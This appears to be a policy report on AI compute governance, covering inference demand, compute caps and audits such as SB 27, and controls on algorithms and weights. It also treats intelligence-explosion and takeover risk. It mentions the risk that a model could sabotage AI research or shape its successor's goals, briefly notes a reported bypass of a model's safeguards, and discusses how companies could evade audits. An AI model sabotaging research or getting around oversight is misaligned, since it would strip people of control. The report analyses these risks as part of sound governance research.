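### How strongly demand responds

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on blockchains whose computations have a practical use, predicts that demand for AI inference will have an elasticity above 1, because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. This is a reasonable guess about the long run, but the available measurements are less clear.

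The most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open model there, so the researchers could compare each company's sales as its price changed from day to day. They found a price elasticity of demand just above 1 and concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely across the whole market in the short run.

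The whole market probably responds even less than this figure implies. When one company cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other companies selling the same model, which adds nothing to total use. Such switching can be large. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that during OpenAI's discounts in July and August 2026, daily use of its mid-range model rose 5.6-fold and of its smallest 13.8-fold, while use of the undiscounted model barely changed. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other laboratories.

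The response could be much stronger over several years, however. A company that sees a lower price today may need months to build a product around it, and day-to-day data can't capture that delayed demand. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that demand is inelastic overall but reports some evidence of a Jevons effect among very cheap models. People built these models into many more products and ran them with longer prompts and more repetitions.

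Demirer and colleagues also found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, even though the best models of 2023 became about 1,000 times cheaper. Many buyers evidently used the savings to move to better models. This may be the most important kind of rebound in AI, and it is left out of calculations that hold capability fixed.

### Separating rebound from other growth

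Total computing capacity has grown quickly by every measure.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5×, down from about 6× in 2023 | Since 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing power | About 3× | 2025 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6×, against 2.6× for computing power | Year to mid-2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | Since 2023 |
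| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | Recent trend |

These figures all come from Epoch AI. The capacity to run agents grew faster than computing power because newer chips improved more at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The elasticity formula gives a rough idea of how much of this growth efficiency could have caused. Cheaper hardware has to enter it differently from better algorithms, because it lowers the price of a task without reducing the number of FLOP the task takes. If hardware becomes h times cheaper,

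change in total compute = g^(e−1) × h^e

The figures in *The Price of Progress* give a g of about 3 and an h of about 1.43 a year. If "just above 1" means an elasticity of 1.1, better algorithms alone would raise total compute by 12% a year, and algorithms and hardware together would raise it by 65%. With both included, an elasticity of 1.3 would raise total compute by about 120%, and an elasticity of 0.7 would reduce it by 8%. Actual computing power grew by 160% in the year to mid-2026.

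This is only a rough check, because the elasticity comes from one inference marketplace, while the chips are also used for training, research and other work such as selecting social media content. But unless demand is much more elastic in the long run than in the short-run estimates, something besides efficiency must have driven much of the growth.

New capabilities are one likely cause. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) connects this growth with demand for coding and agents. Customers were buying work that earlier models could not do at any price. Efficiency also played some part, since an agent that makes hundreds of model calls would have been too expensive for most purposes at 2023 prices, so the two causes are hard to separate.

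Investors' expectations also help explain spending on compute. Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout, much of it arranged before the jump in revenue. The lenders were betting on future demand, so a fall in the current price of a token cannot directly explain the loans.

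The number of tokens processed is a poor measure of demand for chips, because the compute needed per token changes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens processed, both at Google and worldwide, grew about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold. If the share of compute going to inference stayed about the same, the average token must have needed roughly a third as much compute as a year earlier. This matches the estimate of 3× for algorithms, but a shift towards smaller models would have had the same effect.

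### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, many investors briefly expected the opposite of a Jevons effect. They thought that if developers could get the same results from fewer chips, they would buy fewer chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 with far fewer chip-hours than Meta's comparable model, and then released the reasoning model R1 at a price far below OpenAI's. On January 27, as investors sold, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. This erased nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

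Developers bought more compute. Hyperscalers, the technology companies that own most of the world's large data centres, increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

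*Photons = Tokens* (2026) credits DeepSeek's low prices with an "explosion of demand", and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the rise in total spending a classic Jevons paradox. The spending figures support a weaker conclusion, that the investors who sold were wrong about the next two years. A large Jevons effect from DeepSeek's release should have made spending grow faster, but Epoch AI describes the hyperscalers' growth of 70% a year as relatively steady. Companies may have continued with plans they had made before the release.

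### Visible clusters and cheap capabilities

Rising demand helps governments in two ways. The leading developers keep building enormous data centres, which outsiders can find. Epoch AI tracks their construction with satellite images and permits, and reports that the largest data centre's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a regulator could reach most of it through them.

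Demand also keeps chips scarce. Their hourly rental price rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. While every chip has a willing buyer, a company that loses its supplier can't easily find another, which makes export controls and licensing conditions more effective. But this advantage depends on the boom. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If lenders lost confidence, the owners of idle chips would have good reason to rent them cheaply to almost anyone.

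Neither effect stops a fixed capability from becoming cheap, which is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described. If the compute needed for a task falls threefold in a year and the rental price of a chip rises 30%, the task still costs less than half as much. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by 5× to 10× a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 today would cost between $10 and $80 in three years. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

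Growth in the world's total computing power makes a small dangerous project harder to notice. Suppose that training a model with a particular dangerous ability takes 1% of the world's AI computing power for a month. If the compute needed falls threefold each year and the world's stock triples each year, the same project would take about 0.01% two years later. Monitoring the largest data centres would still reveal the next frontier model, but this project would look like any other customer's.

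## Can governments regulate the compute used to run AI?

Governments could regulate inference in the services that AI companies sell, in the companies' internal use of their own models, and at the cloud providers that rent chips to people running open-weight models. Internal use is the most practical to regulate, because only a few companies have the strongest models and an auditor could inspect each one's records. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, would cap the share of compute that these companies use to make AI more capable. Rented chips are the hardest to regulate, because a dangerous use of an open-weight model may need few chips and look like any other customer's work.

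### Services sold to customers

A company that sells access to a model runs the model itself, so it knows how many tokens each account uses and can usually read the text, refuse a request or close the account. A government could therefore require the company to verify customers' identities, keep records and report unusually large workloads, all without measuring any hardware.

Inference scaling is a reason to tie these duties to the size of the workload, because a customer who pays for more tokens gets better results from the same model. Ord noted in October 2025 that OpenAI was charging ten times more for access to the versions that used the most inference. Companies could ask little of ordinary subscribers and check the identity of anyone who wants to use a very large amount of inference.

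Such checks would work better against large campaigns than against a single attack. AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $10 for 50 million tokens, far too little to trigger any sensible reporting rule. Classifiers, models that check requests for signs of misuse, are more likely to catch a small attacker.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a tax on deployed models above a certain level of capability. The tax could slow the economic disruption from AI by making widespread use more expensive, but it would hardly affect someone who wants a few thousand answers for a harmful purpose.

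### Open-weight models on rented hardware

Once a company has published a model's weights, it no longer sees how people use them. But users have to supply the inference compute themselves, and most people who need many chips rent them, so the companies that rent out chips give governments a possible checkpoint.

Proposals for identifying cloud customers have mostly concerned training. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also covers inference, but it limits the capacity a foreign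 data centre can provide to certain companies, regardless of how they use it.

Extending these rules to inference would require a reporting threshold, which is hard to set. Suppose providers had to report anyone who rented 100 H100s for a month. In the earlier example of a 30-billion-parameter model with long conversations, 100 H100s generate about 210,000 tokens a second, or 540 billion a month. That is enough for nearly 11,000 hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each. A customer just below the threshold could therefore make thousands of attempts without appearing in any report. But the same chips could serve only about 5,000 people at once. A chatbot with half a million monthly users might need 100 H100s, so the reports would also include many ordinary small companies.

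Knowing where inference runs doesn't help regulators much either, because a customer can divide it among several providers or countries, and each provider would see only a modest rental. Providers could pool their records, but this would give governments or the providers themselves a detailed picture of many innocent companies' business.

The best argument for identifying customers is that it intrudes on their privacy much less than monitoring their work. A provider can record who rented which chips, and for how long, without reading any prompts. Investigators could then trace an attack to an account, which would give customers with something to hide a reason to go elsewhere. Some could run a smaller model on their own graphics card.

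### Limits on internal use

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and produce training data, often before the public can use them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't limit that use.

The newer proposals respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate rapidly in an "intelligence explosion". A government could try to slow this by delaying the internal use of new models or by limiting the compute used for AI research.

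In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. His plan also includes outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a longer wait of nine months, partly to postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its goals.

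At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the models used for research 2 to 3.5 points behind the newest, and a nine-month wait about 10 points behind. Amodei's shorter wait would therefore mainly provide time for testing. The nine-month wait would slow research much more if AI does much of that research.

Either delay is hard to enforce without records of how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Checking that a new model has not been helping researchers requires accounting for all the compute it could have run on.

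### How a company would account for its compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in November, gives the most detailed plan for such records. The plan combines regular audited reports on how each company divides its compute with a shift of compute away from research that makes AI more capable.

The company would start by logging every workload in a database, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. Research entries would also include the code and datasets. Entries for customer requests would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the results. If an AI agent started a job, the log would identify the agent, so auditors could trace work that no employee had directly ordered.

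The company would then convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the workloads. "Capabilities" work would include training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal inference that supports these. It would also include safety research that makes models more capable as a side effect. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and many edge cases.

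The choice of unit also matters, because H100-equivalents usually ignore memory bandwidth. If a company serves customers on chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory, research will appear to take up more of its compute than it does. Under the plan, companies would publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could at least see how much the reported shares depend on them.

The plan illustrates the result with two invented reports.

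| Use of compute | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer requests that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| *All capabilities work* | *66%* | *20%* |
| Other customer requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Companies might publish such a report every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the research that supposedly has little effect on capabilities and estimate the error in the figures, and an outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen would first make the reports part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later move them into documents that carry greater legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the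 numbers more carefully themselves.

### The 15% cap and the one-year delay

In a version of the plan posted on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

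Any estimate of this kind assumes that companies comply. It also requires figures for how much compute now goes into capabilities work and how strongly progress depends on compute. Cutting the share spent on capabilities from 66%, as in the invented report, to 15% is a 4.4-fold reduction. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a 4.4-fold cut makes it about 2.8 times slower, so progress that would have taken six months takes about 17, a delay of 11 months. If ten times more compute made progress only 2.5 times faster, the delay would be about five months. A year is therefore plausible, but the result depends heavily on how much compute speeds up progress, which nobody has measured well.

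*how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which models a tenfold cut, uses the relationship

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty

where difficulty rises as software improves, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Less compute reduces the research effort. The model assumes that a developer can always build on earlier work and never has to start training again from scratch. Starting again would be much more expensive with a tenth of the compute, so the real delay would probably be somewhat longer than the model predicts.

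### California's SB 27

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. It would also cap the share of compute used for recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before using new models to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name, and that its sponsors were still working out the cost of the evaluations.

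The state could also require that a minimum share of compute go toward reducing risks. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that officials would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could allow limits on how fast or how far capabilities advance.

SB 27 combines the cap from Dean and Larsen's plan with a wait like Amodei's, and lets officials change both. A cap slows all capabilities research, including work by human researchers using older models, while a wait removes only the newest model's help. Once the wait ends, the company can use everything it has.

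The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal deployment to capping compute. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately while a delay has more lasting benefits. That is a good argument for SB 27's design, but the design gives a state agency two difficult settings to adjust every three months. Mowshowitz supports the bill because self-improving AI could be less than a year away, and writes that a year ago the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have been a reason not to support it.

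### What an audit can miss

Auditors would have to catch both compute that a company leaves out of its records and work that it puts in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows, which would weaken the slowdown but not cancel it.

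The definition of capabilities work may cause more trouble than secret data centres. Much safety research also makes models more useful, and under the plan it would compete with ordinary product research for the same 15%. If auditors used a looser definition to protect safety research, companies would have a reason to describe more of their work as safety research. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project suggested that a company could count research as safety work only if it published all the code and results, with limited exceptions. Companies would then gain little from classifying their best ideas as safety work.

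The records would be very sensitive because they would identify users and datasets, and would contain the text of conversations unless the company had agreed with the customer not to keep it. They could also expose a company's best research ideas to an auditor who later works for a rival. Under the plan, the auditor would see the details and the public would see mainly percentages. This would protect customers fairly well from public exposure, but not from a leak or a government that misuses its access. Even the percentages could reveal to competitors when a company had started a large training run.

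### A fixed share of a growing total

A share-based cap may also be a poor way to control progress. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon has mixed feelings about SB 27 for this reason, while supporting other parts of it. A cap of 15% lets a company with ten times as many chips do ten times as much research, and rewards companies for buying more chips.

The 15% cap also allows more research every year as a company's total compute grows. If the total triples annually, then after about 16 months 15% of it equals the 66% the company originally used for research. If it quadruples annually, as Anthropic's compute spending recently has, this takes about 13 months. The cap would therefore delay any given amount of research compute by a little over a year, but the delay wouldn't keep growing unless officials tightened the cap.

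*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on the total compute used for internal research instead of a percentage cap. That would stop a company from expanding its research by building more data centres. Better algorithms would still make each permitted FLOP more productive, so the cap would need to fall over time.

Some critics doubt that compute is the right thing to limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do AI research, better algorithms could speed up progress without more hardware, and that a lack of compute might not stop this acceleration until a late stage. If so, a cap on compute might do too little to slow AI progress when it was most needed.

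The best reply is that automated researchers need compute too. Dean and Larsen's definition counts both the inference used to run these researchers and their experiments towards the 15%, so the cap limits how many automated researchers a company can run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also treats algorithmic progress as dependent on compute. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Tests on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models support the assumed link between training compute and task length, but they are weaker evidence that better algorithms require more compute.

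A cap on the compute used to run AI would become less effective over time. If better software accounts for most of the yearly fall in inference costs, the same amount of compute could run several times as many equally capable AI researchers a year later. A regulator would have to tighten the cap to keep their number constant.

If the cap ended, a company could also move chips from serving customers back to research. Forethought raises this "dry tinder" objection to pausing software progress for years while compute grows perhaps 100-fold, because a later intelligence explosion could then be 25 times faster. The risk is smaller with a 15% cap, but returning research's share to 66% would still increase research compute 4.4-fold almost overnight, so officials would do better to raise the cap gradually.

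### Companies abroad

California can regulate companies that do business there, but it can't slow a laboratory in China. If American companies gave up a year of progress, foreign rivals only months behind might catch up, and the most capable models would then come from developers the rules don't cover.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is probably partly right, but Chinese companies would still make progress on their own. Their shortage of chips would also slow them, provided export controls last.

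These restraints may be enough for a delay of a few months. A delay of several years would probably need an international agreement, and each side would have to check the other's data centres. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for these checks are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably have to require data centres to shut down and rely on inspectors and satellites, because nobody could yet verify that a running data centre was only serving customers.

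## Can governance shift from hardware to algorithms and know-how?

Governments could respond to falling compute requirements by controlling methods and finished models instead of chips. Finished models are easier to control if their developers keep them on their own servers. In June 2026, a US government order led to the withdrawal of two leading models worldwide within hours. Methods are harder to control because an employee can take their knowledge of an important one to a rival. In cryptography and nuclear weapons, secrecy delayed the spread of ideas by a few years, and it mattered most when the ideas were useless without a scarce material.

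### Does a limit on compute also limit discovery?

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress even if ideas were not controlled. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their direct predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and recorded the total speed of the hardware.

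The table gives five examples. The last column estimates how long eight H100s would take to repeat the experiments if each chip ran at 40% of its rated speed of 10^15 operations per second.

| Innovation | FLOP used | Hardware speed, trillion operations per second | On eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2016) | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 | 3.5 hours |
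| RMSNorm, a cheaper way to keep a network's numbers stable (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 12 hours |
| ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips' memory (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 | Too few chips |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 54 hours |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Several were faster ways to do the same calculation. Researchers could check the results without training a whole model, but they still needed many chips to test the methods at scale. A cap of eight H100s would have blocked ZeRO, even though a cap on total FLOP would have allowed it.

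About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, on the order of 10^21 FLOP. About half would also have been possible with eight H100s. Both limits are extremely strict, and the compute cap is a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The caps might restrict research more in the future. Among innovations that used a significant number of FLOP, the number used grew 2.53-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Computing became only about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so researchers were also spending more money. If the trend continues to 2028, the median such innovation will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A fixed cap on research would then become stricter every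 year, whereas a fixed training threshold becomes less able to catch dangerous models.

That trend describes how much compute researchers used when chips were plentiful, which may be much more than they needed. Under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. On the other hand, the papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that showed an idea still helped in large models. The study also gives every innovation equal weight, whether it saved 5% of the compute or 95%.

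In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguished compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which do little for small models or even harm them. They tested some of each by training small GPT-style models at two sizes. Three compute-independent changes, including FlashAttention, together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one.

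The group's estimates from published results are far higher for compute-dependent advances, including a factor of 20 to 50 for the transformer alone. In Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a member of the team suggests that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. This fits the scale-dependence result of Gundlach and colleagues, but the experiments support it only weakly, because the test model had only about 165 million parameters and the classification rests mostly on other people's papers.

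Josephson expects export controls to slow progress by making the biggest breakthroughs harder to find and confirm, while Barnett thinks rival states already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. The transformer partly supports both views. Its inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight chips, so a strict compute cap would have allowed the discovery. But it would have prevented most of the benefit, which appears only in large training runs.

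A cap on compute can also keep researchers from recognizing a valuable idea. Researchers first tested multi-query attention, which saves memory, on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major constraint. Its importance became clear only as models grew. A worldwide cap would limit discovery much more than export controls on one country do, because researchers in a country short of chips can still read about methods tested at scale elsewhere.

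Forethought estimates how such a cap might have affected past progress. If every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of the 21,400-fold that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, and it would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

### Research by AI systems with a fixed supply of chips

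Scale dependence also bears on whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI without more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, starts from a ratio used in many models of this process:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, progress accelerates because each advance speeds up the next. If r is below 1, progress fades because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI speeds up the search. Estimates of r from past data may be too high, because some measured gains came from using a new method in ever larger runs, which would not happen with a fixed supply of chips.

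Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies are likely to compare models only months or a year apart. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, which implies a gain of about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the gain is 2.5-fold.

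On these numbers r falls by about a quarter, because growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain. An r of 1.5 would become 1.14, which still implies an explosion, but an r of 1.2 would become 0.91, which implies no explosion. Even a small correction can therefore change the conclusion unless r is well away from 1. Davidson asks companies to publish both measurements, which would settle the size of the correction much better than further argument.

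### Guarding weights, ideas and people

Model weights are much easier to guard than algorithmic insights. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*. Copying that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, so a company can restrict outgoing traffic and look for unusual transfers. But one sentence is enough to convey the Chinchilla correction, which is that data and model size should be increased equally, and which cut compute needs nearly tenfold at large scale.

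Training data fall somewhere between weights and algorithms, because a finished dataset is bulky, like weights, but the recipe for making it can be short. If better data account for most algorithmic progress, as Epoch AI thinks possible, controls on algorithms alone would miss most of that progress.

Companies can also stop publishing their methods. This needs no new law, and it helps as long as nobody else finds and publishes the same methods. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, so American companies could not have kept those five secret by not publishing their own work. The count does overstate the Chinese share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

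Controls on people raise harder problems. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments enforcing an international halt could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. But researchers could still move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and the interviews would achieve little once AI systems could do the research.

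In peacetime, labour law protects much of this movement. California, where many of the leading companies are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids departing employees to take documents or reveal specific methods, but courts can't easily separate a secret from an engineer's general skill.

Since October 2022, US export law has required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they supply no equipment. A similar rule could cover technical assistance with training AI models. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export controls on model weights would therefore shut some researchers at AI companies out of their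 own work and make foreign talent harder to recruit.

Finally, a company can keep its strongest model for itself or a few selected partners. This slows distillation and lets the company correct or withdraw the model. *The Closing Window* points out that a government gets less assurance from ordering a company to delete a dangerous model. Training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that all of them are gone.

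### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

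The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the Amazon report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order removed a capability that attackers could still get elsewhere.

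On June 26 a second letter let certain trusted partners and their foreign staff use Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give officials earlier access to new models, along with compute for testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls these efforts "significant progress" in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

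The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it restricted every foreigner. It also treated using a model as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that users receive answers without ever seeing the weights. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. But its rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

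Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The formal rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) released in November, covers chips and servers but not models.

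As a policy tool, the order had advantages over a compute threshold. It took effect the same day, it worked regardless of how many FLOP the model had used, and the government could reverse it. It also covered inference, because nobody could use the model, whatever their budget. The order would not have worked if Anthropic had published the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are published, and that export controls can help only if they apply to the right chokepoints.

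The order made the rules much less clear to developers than a threshold does. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, and that nobody could tell why it had singled out Anthropic. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

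In August the administration finished a framework for such releases but did not publish it, and the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the unknowns. With a compute threshold, by contrast, a developer can compare a planned training run's expected FLOP with 10^26.

### What happened with cryptography

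Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. It lets two people who have never met exchange coded messages safely. The agency kept the discovery secret, but academics in the United States found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1977. Secrecy gave Britain a lead of three to six years, but Britain made little use of the invention in that time.

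The United States then tried export controls. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies usually sold weaker versions abroad. PGP, a free program for encrypting email, spread across the internet from 1991 anyway. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, because the controls did not cover books. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that requiring a licence to publish encryption code violated the right to free speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000.

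For years the controls weakened the encryption in ordinary commercial products, while anyone determined to get strong encryption could. The damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force connections to many websites back to the old export-grade keys. Export controls on AI methods could easily follow the same pattern, burdening law-abiding companies more than the people the government is worried about.

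### What happened with nuclear weapons

Nuclear secrecy began as voluntary restraint. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists measured impure graphite, got a worse result, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. The lack of publications also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that it had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

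The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design within about three years. Secrecy about the basic design was evidently not the main obstacle to building a bomb, which also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The plants that make these materials are large, expensive and possible to inspect.

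Chips play a similar role in AI, but better algorithms reduce the need for chips much more than better bomb designs reduce the need for uranium. This makes algorithmic secrets more valuable as long as governments can still control chips. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs nine times as much compute for the same capability. Protecting algorithms is therefore a useful supplement to chip controls but would be a poor replacement, because without those controls there may be no obstacle left once a method leaks.

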